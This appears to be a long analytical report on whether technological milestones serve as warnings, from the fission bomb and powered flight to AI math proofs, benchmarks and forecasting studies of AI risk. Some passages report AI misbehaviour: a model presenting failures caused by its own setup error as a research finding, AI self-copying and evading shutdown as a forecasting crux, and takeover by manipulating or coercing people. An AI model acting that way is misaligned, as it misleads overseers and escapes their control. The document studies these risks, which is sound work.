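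The wartime bomb project spent roughly $1.9 billion, more than 60% of it at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, where plants separated uranium-235, and about 4% at Los Alamos, where physicists designed the bombs. Spending doesn't always track time, but here the most expensive work, at Oak Ridge, also set the schedule. The designers trusted the uranium bomb enough to use it without a full test, and they had almost no uranium-235 to spare for one.

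A bomb could also be made from plutonium. In 1940 Louis Turner of Princeton suggested that this element, then undiscovered, would probably split as readily as uranium-235. A reactor could make it from the common kind of uranium, and ordinary chemistry could extract it. Fermi's group ran the first reactor in December 1942. In 1944 the bomb's design became the main obstacle, because the designers learned that too many nuclei in reactor-made plutonium split on their own. The simple design that suited uranium would have fizzled, so Los Alamos had to invent a harder one. The plutonium bomb was ready first and was tested on July 16, 1945, three weeks before Hiroshima.

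Bohr had therefore correctly identified what limited the uranium route but drawn the wrong conclusion from it. Teller remembered that when Bohr saw the wartime project, he remarked that the Americans had indeed turned the country into a factory. How long an obstacle lasts depends on how much people will spend to remove it, and in early 1939 few physicists were thinking about how much a government at war would spend.

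### Powered flight, penicillin and the laser

In September 1901 Wilbur Wright told a meeting of engineers in Chicago that flying machines faced three kinds of difficulty: the wings, the engine, and balancing and steering in the air. He thought the first two were already largely solved, and that the age of flying machines would arrive once someone solved the third. That same month the astronomer Simon Newcomb argued in *McClure's Magazine* that building an airship able to carry even one man at will would require the discovery of a new metal or a new force.

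Wright was much closer. Samuel Langley, head of the Smithsonian Institution, built an aircraft with an engine of about 52 horsepower, and it crashed into the Potomac twice in late 1903. The Wrights, who had spent years learning to control gliders, flew that December with about 12 horsepower. Wright had still underrated the first difficulty, and the brothers had to test wing shapes in a wind tunnel before their gliders lifted as they should. By his own later account, he told his brother in 1901 that men would not fly for fifty years. Like Szilard in December 1938, Wright had identified the obstacle correctly but, after discouraging experiments, badly overestimated how long it would last.

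Alexander Fleming saw early that penicillin might be useful but did not solve the problem of purifying it. In his 1929 paper he suggested that the mold's product might work as an antiseptic, even by injection, but the paper's title mentioned only a laboratory use, isolating a bacterium then linked to influenza. Penicillin was hard to purify because it kept breaking down. Howard Florey, Ernst Chain and colleagues at Oxford purified enough for a trial in May 1940, when they infected eight mice with a lethal dose of bacteria and treated four. The treated mice survived the night and the others died. The first seriously ill patient they treated, a policeman, began to recover in 1941, then relapsed and died when the supply ran out. By then the main problem was producing enough penicillin, which American laboratories and manufacturers solved with better strains of mold and deep fermentation tanks.

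Experts on lasers ruled out a material that later worked. Arthur Schawlow and Charles Townes published the theory of the laser in 1958, and in 1959 Schawlow told a conference that pink ruby was unsuitable. One reason for doubt was a measurement suggesting that ruby turned only about 1% of the light it absorbed into the glow a laser needs. Theodore Maiman repeated the measurement, got about 75%, and built the first laser from pink ruby in May 1960. A leading physics journal rejected his paper, and his assistant joked that the laser was a solution looking for a problem. Experts' view of the obstacles depended on published measurements, and an incorrect one had made ruby look unsuitable, much as the wrong mass of helium had made beryllium look promising.

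### Project Hindsight and TRACES

These cases were picked for their fame, which is a poor way to choose a sample. Two US government agencies tried a more systematic approach in the 1960s.

*Project Hindsight* (Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering, 1969) covered 20 weapons and other pieces of military equipment, including missiles, torpedoes, a howitzer, a radar and a transport aircraft. Teams of scientists and engineers compared most of them with an earlier model, looked for science or technology that the earlier model had not used, and traced each advance to its origin. They counted "events", each consisting of a new idea and the work that first examined or tested it. They documented 710, nearly all after 1945, and estimated that an exhaustive search would have found two or three times as many.

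A single event or a handful of events almost never accounted for much of a system's improvement. The new howitzer, the simplest case, was lighter than its predecessor and fired about 40% farther, thanks to five to seven events. Going from the Minuteman I missile to the Minuteman II took about 50 events. The investigators used the transistor to explain why they counted every event equally. It would have done little for a missile's guidance computer if the other components had stayed large, leaky and heavy. They thought the first fission bomb was probably an exception, because relatively few events in physics explained the capability.

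Project Hindsight also found at least three cases, the Bullpup and Lance missiles and the C-141 transport aircraft, in which development began after officials were wrongly assured that the necessary knowledge was in hand. About 41% of the events for Lance came after its development had started, as did 60% of those for the Minuteman II. The investigators blamed engineers' habit of extrapolating from experience, which worked less well for more advanced systems. They also sampled important scientific contributions from outside the circle of recognized experts. In those cases, the researcher's peers knew about the approach and disagreed sharply about its merits, and the researcher who succeeded had left the group and found new funding.

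The other study, *Technology in Retrospect and Critical Events in Science*, or TRACES (National Science Foundation, 1968), traced five mostly civilian innovations to their origins, some as far back as the 1850s: magnetic ferrites (used in computer memory), the video tape recorder, oral contraceptives, the electron microscope, and matrix isolation, a technique for studying reactive molecules by freezing them in place. About 70% of the events it traced were "nonmission" research, done for understanding rather than for a particular use.

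This seemed to contradict an interim account of Project Hindsight, which had classed 91% of its events as technology and 9% as science, with only 0.3% coming from undirected research. Each result suited its sponsor, since the Defense Department wanted efficient weapons development and the National Science Foundation funded basic research. But much of the gap probably comes from how the studies were designed. Hindsight mostly studied improvements to existing weapons and looked back about 20 years, which excluded most of the older science the weapons relied on. TRACES studied new inventions, traced their origins as far back as it could, and stopped at the point of innovation, before the later engineering that makes up much of Hindsight's lists. Its teams also had more freedom in classifying events.

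A later study shows how much the findings depend on where the tracing starts. Lyons, Chait and Long (2006), in *Critical Technology Events in the Development of Selected Army Weapons Systems*, identified 134 critical events behind a tank, a helicopter and two missiles. Most came late in development, but Lyons and colleagues counted only improvements over the previous model, so they warn against concluding that basic research mattered little. They could have traced the tank's infrared sights back to quantum theory and found critical events all along the way.

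All three studies make it unlikely that one breakthrough usually supplies most of a new capability, but a single breakthrough could still determine when the capability arrives. Suppose a system needs 50 advances and 49 exist. The timing then depends on the fiftieth, however little it adds to the final performance, yet a historian tracing the system later would record it as one event in 50. Neither Hindsight nor TRACES was designed to find the advance that came last or held up the others. Even for the fission bomb, Hindsight's likely exception, a few discoveries in physics made the weapon possible, but the years of industrial work that followed determined the date.

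Both studies also started from successes, so they can show how many advances contributed to a working missile but not how many equally promising advances led nowhere. A forecaster looking at a new result needs to know both.

### Scoring old forecasts

Another approach is to grade old predictions. In *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (2002), Richard Albright graded 100 innovations that Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener had called very likely to appear in the last third of the twentieth century. About 80% of the forecasts in computing and communications proved correct, compared with fewer than half in the other fields. Alexander Kott and Philip Perconti (2018) graded forecasts from the 1990s about military technology around 2020. They judged overall accuracy to be quite high, and found that forecasts about gathering and processing information were significantly more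 accurate than those about physical effects.

Shannon Fye and colleagues tested nine attributes of technology forecasts in *An Examination of Factors Affecting Accuracy in Technology Forecasts* (2013) and found that only the method and the time horizon had a statistically significant effect on accuracy. Shorter-term forecasts were more accurate. Quantitative methods, such as extending a trend, gave the most accurate dates, but forecasts from experts had the largest share of events that eventually happened. Szilard and Wright fit this pattern. Forecasts were also as likely to be too late as too early, so a simple correction, such as adding ten years to an expert's date, would not work.

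These results are more encouraging than the famous misjudgements, but the graders generally checked whether and when a predicted technology appeared, not whether the forecaster had identified the obstacle holding it back. Choosing a milestone requires identifying that obstacle. Soddy, for example, in effect predicted atomic energy correctly in 1903 without knowing that neutrons existed.

### Hindsight bias and selective memory

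In 1975, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff had people read accounts of obscure events, including a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. Readers who were told the outcome rated it as having been more likely than readers who weren't, and were largely unaware that knowing it had influenced them. Similarly, secondary neutrons look in hindsight like the obvious thing to have watched for in 1934.

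Later recollections have the same problem. Decades afterwards, the physicist Philip Morrison summed up his reaction to the news of fission as "Bombs", while a classmate remembered thinking of an energy machine. Both may be accurate, but Badash and colleagues trust documents from 1939, such as Dunning's notebook, more. By that standard, Szilard's patent and the letter withdrawing it are strong evidence. Fermi's 10% estimate, Bohr's remark about a huge factory and Wright's fifty-year prediction are weaker because they come from later recollections.

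Selection bias may be a bigger problem than faulty memory. People repeat Rutherford's moonshine remark because fission followed so soon. They seldom mention the chemist who wondered in 1900 whether radium would soon light bicycles, or the newspaper that announced in January 1933 that science was "ready to harness vast force". Anyone who had treated each of these as a warning would have raised false alarms for more than thirty years. If enough people guess at the missing breakthrough, someone will guess correctly by luck, and historians will write about that person. Luck is a poor explanation for Szilard's general idea, since he had a worked-out mechanism and a dated patent, but he favored the wrong elements.

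A plain hit rate can be misleading. A skeptic who predicted on every New Year's Day from 1900 to 1942 that nobody would achieve a nuclear chain reaction in the next five years would have been right 38 times out of 43, or 88% of the time. But the first reactor ran in December 1942, so the skeptic would have been wrong in all five years when a warning would have been useful.

A fair test would start with a complete set of judgements, such as every signed prediction in certain journals over certain years, collected without regard to how things turned out and including technologies that never arrived. Graders would need the exact wording, including qualifications like Rutherford's, and would separately score what each prediction said about the outcome, the obstacle and the date. Where possible, someone who didn't know the outcome would decide what each prediction meant before anyone graded it.

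The test would also need to count false alarms and misses separately. Suppose forecasters named 40 milestones in advance, AI systems later reached all of them, and the danger followed within five years in 10 cases. Suppose the danger also arrived two more times without any milestone beforehand. The milestones would then have preceded 10 of the 12 dangers, but 30 of the 40 milestones would have been false alarms.

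## What AI milestones were expected to signal and what followed

One set of forecasts about AI comes close to that fair test. In 2022 the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament collected probabilities from 169 people on a fixed list of questions, and its organizers later scored every question whose answer had become known. But the questions were about whether and when things would happen, so the scores don't show whether forecasters were right about what a milestone would lead to.

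### When the milestones arrived

The participants were experts in the subjects of the questions and "superforecasters", generalists with strong records in earlier forecasting contests. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability each group had put on what actually happened by mid-2025:

| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
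| Score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU, multiple-choice questions in many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY, questions about long passages | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Better language models drove all four of these outcomes, so they look more like one large surprise than four separate ones. Even so, the superforecasters' forecasts imply at most a 2.3% chance of all four happening, and the experts' forecasts at most 8.6%. If the outcomes had been unrelated, the superforecasters' forecasts would imply a chance of about 1 in 32,000.

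The same participants were too optimistic about climate technology. Superforecasters expected equipment to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, but it captured 0.01 million. Making all their predicted dates earlier would therefore not have fixed their forecasts. Extending the current trend did better than individual participants, and their combined forecasts didn't clearly beat it. This is partly because many of the 38 scored questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events.

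The tournament also provides some evidence that skill at predicting when milestones will arrive doesn't make forecasters better at judging their consequences. The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on short-term questions and their views on the risks of the coming century.

### Chess, Go and conversation

In 1958 Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon, who had written an early chess program, argued that with a successful chess machine "one would seem to have penetrated to the core of human intellectual endeavor". Newell and Simon also predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, almost three decades after their deadline. It examined around 200 million positions a second on chips built for chess, and IBM retired it soon afterwards. Programs that could write an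 essay or hold a general conversation arrived about 25 years later and drew little on it.

Attention then moved to Go, which has too many possible moves for that kind of search. George Johnson wrote in the *New York Times* in 1997 that a computer victory over a human champion would be a sign that artificial intelligence was "truly beginning to become as good as the real thing". The astrophysicist Piet Hut told Johnson that such a victory might take a hundred years. In March 2016, 19 years later, DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players.

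AlphaGo could only play Go, and later Go programs had strange weaknesses. In 2023 an amateur, Kellin Pelrine, beat a leading one in 14 games out of 15 with a tactic that another computer program had found. But AlphaGo improved by playing against itself, and that method worked elsewhere. A successor learned chess and the Japanese game shogi in 2017, and in 2024 DeepMind used a similar approach on formal proofs to reach silver-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad. No comparable advances followed Deep Blue's victory. The methods the two programs used were a better guide to what would come next than the victories themselves.

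In 1950, Alan Turing predicted that by about 2000 an average questioner would have no more than a 70% chance of telling a computer from a person after five minutes, and that people would "speak of machines thinking without expecting to be contradicted". A chatbot reached the first target in 2014, when it fooled 10 of 30 judges by posing as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, which gave them a reason to excuse its mistakes. Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen reported a much more convincing pass in 2025. Their judges talked to a person and a machine at the same time, and picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time when it was told to play a persona.

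Turing's prediction that people would be able to speak of machines thinking without expecting to be contradicted has still not come true. When a language model passed a Turing test in 2025, hundreds of millions of people were already using such systems, so the result came too late to signal how useful they would be.

### From Olympiad gold to the Riemann hypothesis

In July 2025, several AI models solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for high school students. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), the result shocked mathematicians but did not necessarily mean that AI would do important research, because Olympiad problems are "challenging puzzles with known answers, not open questions". This interpretation was reasonable, but it would have reassured people for only about a year.

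In July 2026, according to Fortune (2026), an AI model resolved the Jacobian conjecture, a problem open since 1939 about when a polynomial transformation can be reversed. On October 6, OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) puts the share of full solutions at 63%, with special cases solved in another 27%. Each result took about three hours of ordinary computing, which the paper very roughly prices at $100 to $1,000. OpenAI had tried about 4,000 problems, so the model fully solved about 6% of them.

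One of the October papers concerned the Riemann hypothesis, which says that all the "nontrivial" zeros of a certain function have real part exactly 1/2. These zeros govern how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. The paper proved that none has real part above 7/8. Leech and colleagues quote the mathematician Frank Calegari's view that nobody had imagined proving this without also proving the full hypothesis. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) reports that Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee working with internal Claude models, proved the full hypothesis six weeks later, on November 20. It also reports that AI systems and people relying heavily on them had solved dozens of open problems within a few months.

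So Olympiad gold was a good warning that AI would soon do research mathematics, though it did not show that AI already could. The mathematician Daniel Litt told Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, that gold was "a pretty good baseline" for the hardest problems AI could then solve. By September, *A beginning for mathematics* (Litt, 2026) described systems that resolved major open questions on their own, three years after AI couldn't reliably add two numbers. Litt found another year of such progress hard to imagine but expected it.

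The proofs' implications beyond mathematics are less clear. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) wrote that he knew of no direct practical uses for the October results, but had no doubt that the ideas in them would lead to some if mathematicians came to understand those ideas. In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, a declaration that Tao (2026) published, 25 Fields Medalists said that solving problems was "only a tool and proxy" for understanding, and that solving a famous problem had always been a certain sign of new insight.

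Mathematicians disagree about whether it still is. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Roman Sauer reports finding a favorite technique of his in "deeply creative" solutions to two very different problems. But Leech and colleagues quote a reader who saw "nothing much" original in the 7/8 paper, which describes its contribution as making two existing methods compatible.

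### The same models at ordinary work

Epoch AI also tests models on its own staff's tasks, such as planning research projects and designing graphics. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) graded the output against the standards they apply to employees. The two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average, but Epoch would have rejected or sent back every piece of work. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a limit so low that 22% of runs couldn't return an answer, then reported the failures as a key finding about the models it was testing.

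A month later, Hong (2026) found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models, including the two that lead Epoch's index of benchmark scores, met the employee standard on any task. These tests somewhat understate AI's abilities, because Hong and colleagues had removed a basic charting task once Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try. Epoch now partly automates that step.

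A model that meets most of a task's requirements can still be nearly useless without supervision. If a task has ten requirements and a model meets each one independently 65% of the time, it will meet all ten in about 1% of attempts. At 95% on each, it would meet all ten in about 60% of attempts. Real requirements aren't independent, but the example shows how steady progress could have little effect on a workplace for years and then change it a lot quite quickly.

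Epoch AI considered GDPval, OpenAI's benchmark of realistic tasks from many occupations, the best candidate for a leading indicator of job automation. GPT-5.2 matched industry experts on it soon after the benchmark came out, but the economic effects stayed small. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) points out that such tasks are well defined and mostly self-contained, unlike much of a real job. AI does worse on whole freelance projects but is improving fast. The share it completed to a paying client's standard rose from 2.5% to 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*.

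### Why a task can fall by itself

Human abilities tend to occur together. Someone who can prove a hard theorem can usually also explain it, learn from yesterday's mistakes and notice when a bad setting has spoiled an experiment. An employer can therefore learn a lot about a person from one difficult test. We can learn less about a machine this way, because it may have passed by a method no person could use, such as examining 200 million chess positions a second or attempting 4,000 open problems.

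Training widens the gap. A computer can check a formal proof or run a piece of code, so developers can reward a model for millions of correct answers without a person reading any of them. Research plans can't be checked as easily. Even where checking is easy, skill in one field doesn't guarantee skill in another. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra set a record on Epoch's mathematics index but trailed Fable 5.1 on the software one.

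Milestones are hard to choose because the clear test each one needs also gives developers something to train on. The results that are easiest to agree on will therefore tend to come before the general ability they were supposed to signal.

### The complaint about moving goalposts

Many people who follow AI think this kind of explanation is too convenient. If critics can always decide afterwards that a task never needed real intelligence, no result will count as a warning to them. The computer scientist Larry Tesler summed up the pattern as "Intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet." The blogger thezvi recalls in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* that people used to gloat about how bad language models were at mathematics.

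One way to test the complaint is to check what the critics wrote beforehand. The mathematician William Thurston, who died in 2012, said that the product of mathematics was understanding and "not theorems, by themselves". Bessis (2026) built an argument on that remark in *The fall of the theorem economy*, published in April, before the wave of proofs. The philosopher John Searle argued in 1980 that a program could converse convincingly without understanding anything, decades before any program conversed that well. The central claim of the medalists' declaration was therefore an old one, even though the declaration came after AI had begun solving major problems.

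Some people changed their standard with good reason, because the evidence went against what they had believed. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter had guessed in 1979 that programs able to beat anyone at chess would "not be exclusively chess players" but would have general intelligence. In 1996, when Deep Blue was close to Kasparov's level, he concluded that "you can bypass deep thinking in playing chess". Timothy Nguyen, a researcher at Google DeepMind, takes the same view of mathematics in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), writing that if celebrated problems turn out not to be especially hard for AI, that is itself a discovery.

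Experts have said that several tasks would require something like general intelligence, but machines have since done them without it. This record should lower our confidence in the next claim that AI can't do a task without a deep breakthrough.

For many dangers, the dispute about real intelligence doesn't matter, because the milestone is itself the harmful act or a step that the harm requires. A program that breaks into a power company's network by trying a million things is dangerous whether or not it understands what it is doing. Winning at chess, by contrast, was interesting mainly as a sign of something else.

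### Newman's indicators

Another way to avoid changing the criteria later is to list the expected signs in advance. Steve Newman, a software entrepreneur who helped create what became Google Docs, did this in *What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?* (January 2025). He defined AGI as AI that can cost-effectively replace people in more than 95% of economic activity, described a slow and a fast path to it, and listed what the public should see on the fast one. One item concerned long tasks, and Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* describes success on very large software engineering projects when the results are easy to check.

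| Newman's indicator | Late 2026 | Basis for the score |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning models keep improving at mathematics and coding | Met | Proofs of famous open problems |
| The gains extend to tasks without clear right answers | Partly met | Hong and colleagues found models weaker at open-ended work |
| AI handles work that doesn't fit in one tidy chat | Partly met | 15.8% of freelance projects done to a client's standard |
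| Fewer silly mistakes and more resistance to trickery | Unclear | GPT-6 Astra took its own setup error for a finding |
| Agents work for hours in open settings, with wide adoption | Partly met | Strong in software, weaker elsewhere |
| People use AI for longer and longer tasks | Met in software | Very large projects, when results are easy to check |
| AI fits into a workplace as a new hire would | Not met | No model reached Epoch's employee standard |
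| A larger model brings broad gains, preferably by the end of 2025 | Unclear | Broad gains, but developers seldom publish model sizes |
| Spending on data centers keeps growing geometrically | Met | Steep growth in both years |
| At least one new technique a year as important as reasoning models | Not clearly met | Agents keep notes, but most models still don't learn continuously |

Newman expected that if AGI was only a few years away, there would be major progress on many of these in 2025 and on "more or less all of them" in 2026. By that standard, the world is not clearly on the fast path. But several predictions for the slow path have more clearly failed. In that scenario, AI would find problems that take a person more than a few hours especially difficult, and the remarkable mathematics scores of late 2024 would turn out to be partly illusory.

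The fast scenario also includes an "awkward intermediate period" in which AI is far better than people at self-contained mathematics and coding but still limited at tasks like setting research agendas. This describes late 2026 well. But the slow scenario also has AI doing best on self-contained problems, so the two differ mainly in how long this stage lasts. Newman thought the most important indicator was how much AI is speeding up AI research, but he doubted outsiders would be able to see it.

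### Cotra's milestones

Ajeya Cotra, editor of the newsletter Planned Obsolescence (2026), made ten narrower predictions in January 2026. In each of five areas, Cotra gave AI about an 80% chance of managing one task by the end of the year and about a 20% chance of managing a harder one. If those probabilities were right, AI would manage about five of the ten. By mid-August it had beaten a Pokémon game about as fast as a ten-year-old might and earned a perfect score at the 2026 Olympiad, and it could probably produce a simple commercial-quality visual novel. Whether it could manage a fourth task, writing a paper fit for a top mathematics journal, was arguable, because it had proved suitable theorems but might not have been able to explain them well enough.

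AI did much less well at planning. Cotra found no clear case of AI organizing a child's birthday party from start to finish, though it seemed to have all the component skills, and it was far from being able to plan a wedding for 100 guests. Overall, Cotra judged that the milestones were arriving 30% to 50% faster than expected, but did not automatically raise the odds of more extreme events to match. One reason was that Cotra had chosen the tasks partly because they were easy to specify, which also makes them easier for AI.

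Cotra's other proposal was a milestone tied directly to the danger. The term "AGI" is so loose that enthusiasts can declare it met, as the commentator Dean Ball more or less did for Claude Opus 4.5. In Planned Obsolescence, Cotra suggested forecasting a "self-sufficient AI population" instead. This means AI systems that, with the chips, power plants, factories and robots they depend on, could keep making copies of themselves indefinitely if every human suddenly died. Cotra thought such a population might exist within five years and more likely than not would within ten.

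A self-sufficient AI population is a milestone with an unusually clear connection to harm, because AI systems that killed everyone before reaching it would also destroy themselves. The milestone is also hard to redefine as something weaker. Two people who both say that AGI is here may find that one of them considers a self-sufficient AI population absurd, which shows them where they disagree.

Self-sufficient AI would probably arrive too late to serve as a warning. Cotra notes that AI systems might take over while still manipulating or coercing people into doing physical work for them, and that safety measures shouldn't wait for full self-sufficiency. There would also be a period when a few people still did some of the work and nobody knew whether the machines could manage without them. Cotra finds the milestone more useful for working backward to earlier signs. An AI system that tried to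 take over before it was self-sufficient would have to take steps toward self-sufficiency, and people could watch for those steps.

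## Calculating how much a demonstration should move a forecast

Someone who sees an early step toward self-sufficient AI, or toward any other danger, still has to decide how much more likely the danger now is. That depends on how much more likely the step would be if the danger were near than if it weren't. An impressive result can be almost as likely in either case.

### Odds and likelihood ratios

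Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability, is simplest with odds. A probability P is the same as odds of P/(1 − P), so a 10% chance is odds of 1 to 9. Let U be the outcome, for instance a dangerous system within five years, and let S be the signal. Then

P(U | S) / P(not U | S) = [P(U) / P(not U)] × [P(S | U) / P(S | not U)].

The vertical bar means "given". The left side is the odds after the signal occurs, the first bracket is the odds beforehand, and the second bracket is the likelihood ratio. If the signal is equally common whether or not the danger is near, the ratio is 1 and the forecast should not change, however remarkable the demonstration.

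Suppose forecasters put the chance of danger at 10% and are considering two signals. Signal A has a 20% chance of occurring. They would raise their forecast to 30% if it occurred and lower it to 5% if it didn't. Signal B is spectacular but has only a 1% chance of occurring. They would raise their forecast to 90% if it occurred and lower it to 9.2% if it didn't. For each signal, the average of the two possible forecasts, weighted by their chances, must equal the current forecast of 10%. People who would worry more if a signal occurred, but no less if it didn't, are breaking this rule.

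Signal A moves the odds from 1/9 to 3/7, so its likelihood ratio is 27/7, or about 3.9. Signal B moves them from 1/9 to 9, a ratio of 81. Signal B is therefore much stronger evidence if it occurs. But the forecasters have to choose which signals to watch before they know which will occur, and the likelihood ratio doesn't account for how likely a signal is to occur.

### Value of information

Value of information takes that into account. Dai, Piao and colleagues (2026), in *CruxBench*, define it as the expected fall in entropy, a measure of uncertainty. For an event with probability x, entropy is

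H(x) = −x log₂ x − (1 − x) log₂(1 − x).

The unit is the bit. Entropy is 1 bit at 50%, where uncertainty is greatest, and zero at 0% and 100%. The value of a signal is then

VOI = H(p) − [q × H(p₁) + (1 − q) × H(p₀)],

where p is the current forecast, q is the chance that the signal occurs, p₁ is the forecast if it occurs and p₀ is the forecast if it doesn't. For the two signals this gives

A: 0.469 − (0.20 × 0.881 + 0.80 × 0.286) = 0.064 bits

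B: 0.469 − (0.01 × 0.469 + 0.99 × 0.443) = 0.026 bits.

Learning for certain whether the danger was near would be worth the full 0.469 bits. Signal A is worth about 14% of that and Signal B less than 6%. The reason is easier to see in 1,000 imaginary situations of this kind, with the danger near in 100 of them:

| | Signal A | Signal B |
|---|---|---|
| Signal occurs, danger near | 60 | 9 |
| Signal occurs, danger not near | 140 | 1 |
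| No signal, danger near | 40 | 91 |
| No signal, danger not near | 760 | 899 |

Anyone who relied on Signal B would get no warning of 91 out of 100 dangers. Signal A would miss 40 but would also raise 140 false alarms, and whether that is acceptable depends on the consequences of each false alarm.

A plan for Signal B is still worth having, since little is lost if nobody uses it. Value of information also doesn't account for what people will do with the forecast. A government that would act only on a forecast above 50% would never act on Signal A alone. It might do better to lower that threshold than to wait for Signal B.

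### The adversarial collaboration on AI risk

The Forecasting Research Institute used a version of this measure to study a disagreement from its 2022 tournament, in which experts rated the threat from AI much higher than superforecasters did. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that four months of discussion did not materially change either side's view.

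The institute tried again in April and May 2023 with 22 people, as Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. The 11 skeptics were nine superforecasters and two experts. The 11 "concerned" participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject, many of them recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project. The question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years.

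The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. They argued on an online forum, and every two weeks each had a call with someone from the other side, in which they summarized each other's views and looked for "cruxes". A crux was a question whose answer, usually known by 2030, would change their minds about the catastrophe. Participants and organizers suggested about 250 possible cruxes. Participants then made ten-minute forecasts on 33 of them and spent about an hour on each of four. For each, they estimated the chance of the event and the chance of the catastrophe if the event happened. The organizers then calculated the chance of the catastrophe if the event didn't happen, using the rule that the two conditional forecasts, weighted by how likely the event was to happen or not, must average to the current forecast.

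The table shows some of the median forecasts of catastrophe. Each figure is a separate median, so a row may mix different people's answers.

| Event by 2030 | Concerned, if yes | Concerned, if no | Skeptics, if yes | Skeptics, if no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three of five named AI safety researchers halve their risk estimates | 6% | 32.4% | 0.10% | 0.10% |
| Superforecasters' median for extinction by AI reaches 5% | 28% | 16.7% | 1.0% | 0.02% |
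| Major powers are at war for a year | 40% | 18.9% | 0.20% | 0.12% |
| Evaluators find that AI can copy itself, gain resources and evade shutdown | 25% | 22.8% | 1.0% | 0.10% |
| AI solves novel mathematics problems | 20% | 23.8% | 0.12% | 0.10% |
| US economic growth averages at least 4% a year | 25% | 25% | 0.10% | 0.10% |

Each group's most informative question was whether people it trusted would change their minds. This helps little in choosing a milestone, because those people would need other evidence first. The next most informative question for skeptics was whether top superforecasters would come to think that a technology able to cause human extinction was over 90% likely to exist by 2100. For the concerned group, it was whether major powers would go to war.

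None of the questions was very informative. The best question for the concerned group was worth 2.4% of the maximum to the group's median member, and the best for the skeptics was worth 1.2%. Even when Rosenberg and colleagues picked each person's own best question, the median was 5.3% for the concerned group and 9.5% for the skeptics. Signal A, at 14%, would have been more informative than most of the questions that 22 well-informed people found in two months.

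The median concerned participant gave the mathematics result a 10% chance by 2030, and the median skeptic gave it 20%. AI was proving famous conjectures by 2026. But both groups had said in advance that such a result would barely change their forecasts of catastrophe. Someone who now treats the proofs as a major warning of extinction might be right, but disagrees with both sides of the 2023 debate.

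### How little the gap closed

The question that would have brought the two sides closest was the one about AI copying itself and evading shutdown. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate it with a typical pair, a skeptic at 0.2% and a concerned participant at 22.9%, who were 22.7 percentage points apart. If evaluators found these abilities, the concerned participant would go up to 30.5% while the skeptic would hardly move, so the gap would widen to about 30 points. If evaluators had found nothing by the end of 2030, the concerned participant would drop to 19.4% and the gap would shrink to about 19. The pair's combined estimate of the chance of a positive finding was 22%. Rosenberg and colleagues put the expected gap at 21.48 points, about 5% smaller than before. (A simple weighted average of the two gaps gives 21.7.)

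So most of the expected agreement comes from the concerned participant becoming less worried if the demonstration doesn't happen. According to the institute's summary, *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, skeptics typically found theoretical arguments unpersuasive but would change their views after real demonstrations of dangerous abilities. This demonstration would raise the median skeptic's forecast tenfold, from 0.1% to 1%. But the median skeptic gave it only a 1% chance of happening, which makes it a Signal B.

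By the end of the project, the skeptics' median had moved from 0.10% to 0.12% and the concerned group's from 25% to 20%. Even these small shifts may not have resulted from the arguments. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their forecasts attributed the change to new attention to AI risk from policymakers and the public. Misunderstanding doesn't seem to be the main reason the groups moved so little, because each side could summarize the other's case well. Small shifts are also common when opponents work together. In a survey of scholars who had done so, *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, only about 34% reported that beliefs had changed, though another 41% gave more complicated answers.

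One possible reason is that events before 2030 can't reveal much about 2100. Another, which *All forecasting is conditional forecasting* raises, is that people who disagree often see the world differently, so a shared list of conditional questions may leave out what divides them. The collaboration did not find a near-term demonstration that both sides would accept as decisive. A milestone for a narrower harm a few years away might be more informative, since other things would have less time to affect the outcome.

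### Conditional trees

The institute also tried to get better questions from experts. For *Conditional Trees* (2024), McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues interviewed 21 specialists in AI and existential risk and three superforecasters for about an hour each. A conditional tree starts with a person's current forecast, here of human extinction caused by AI by 2100. It then branches on whether an event happens, with a new forecast on each branch, and can branch again at later events. Interviewers usually asked for one path of increasingly strong warning signs, for example in 2030, 2050 and 2070.

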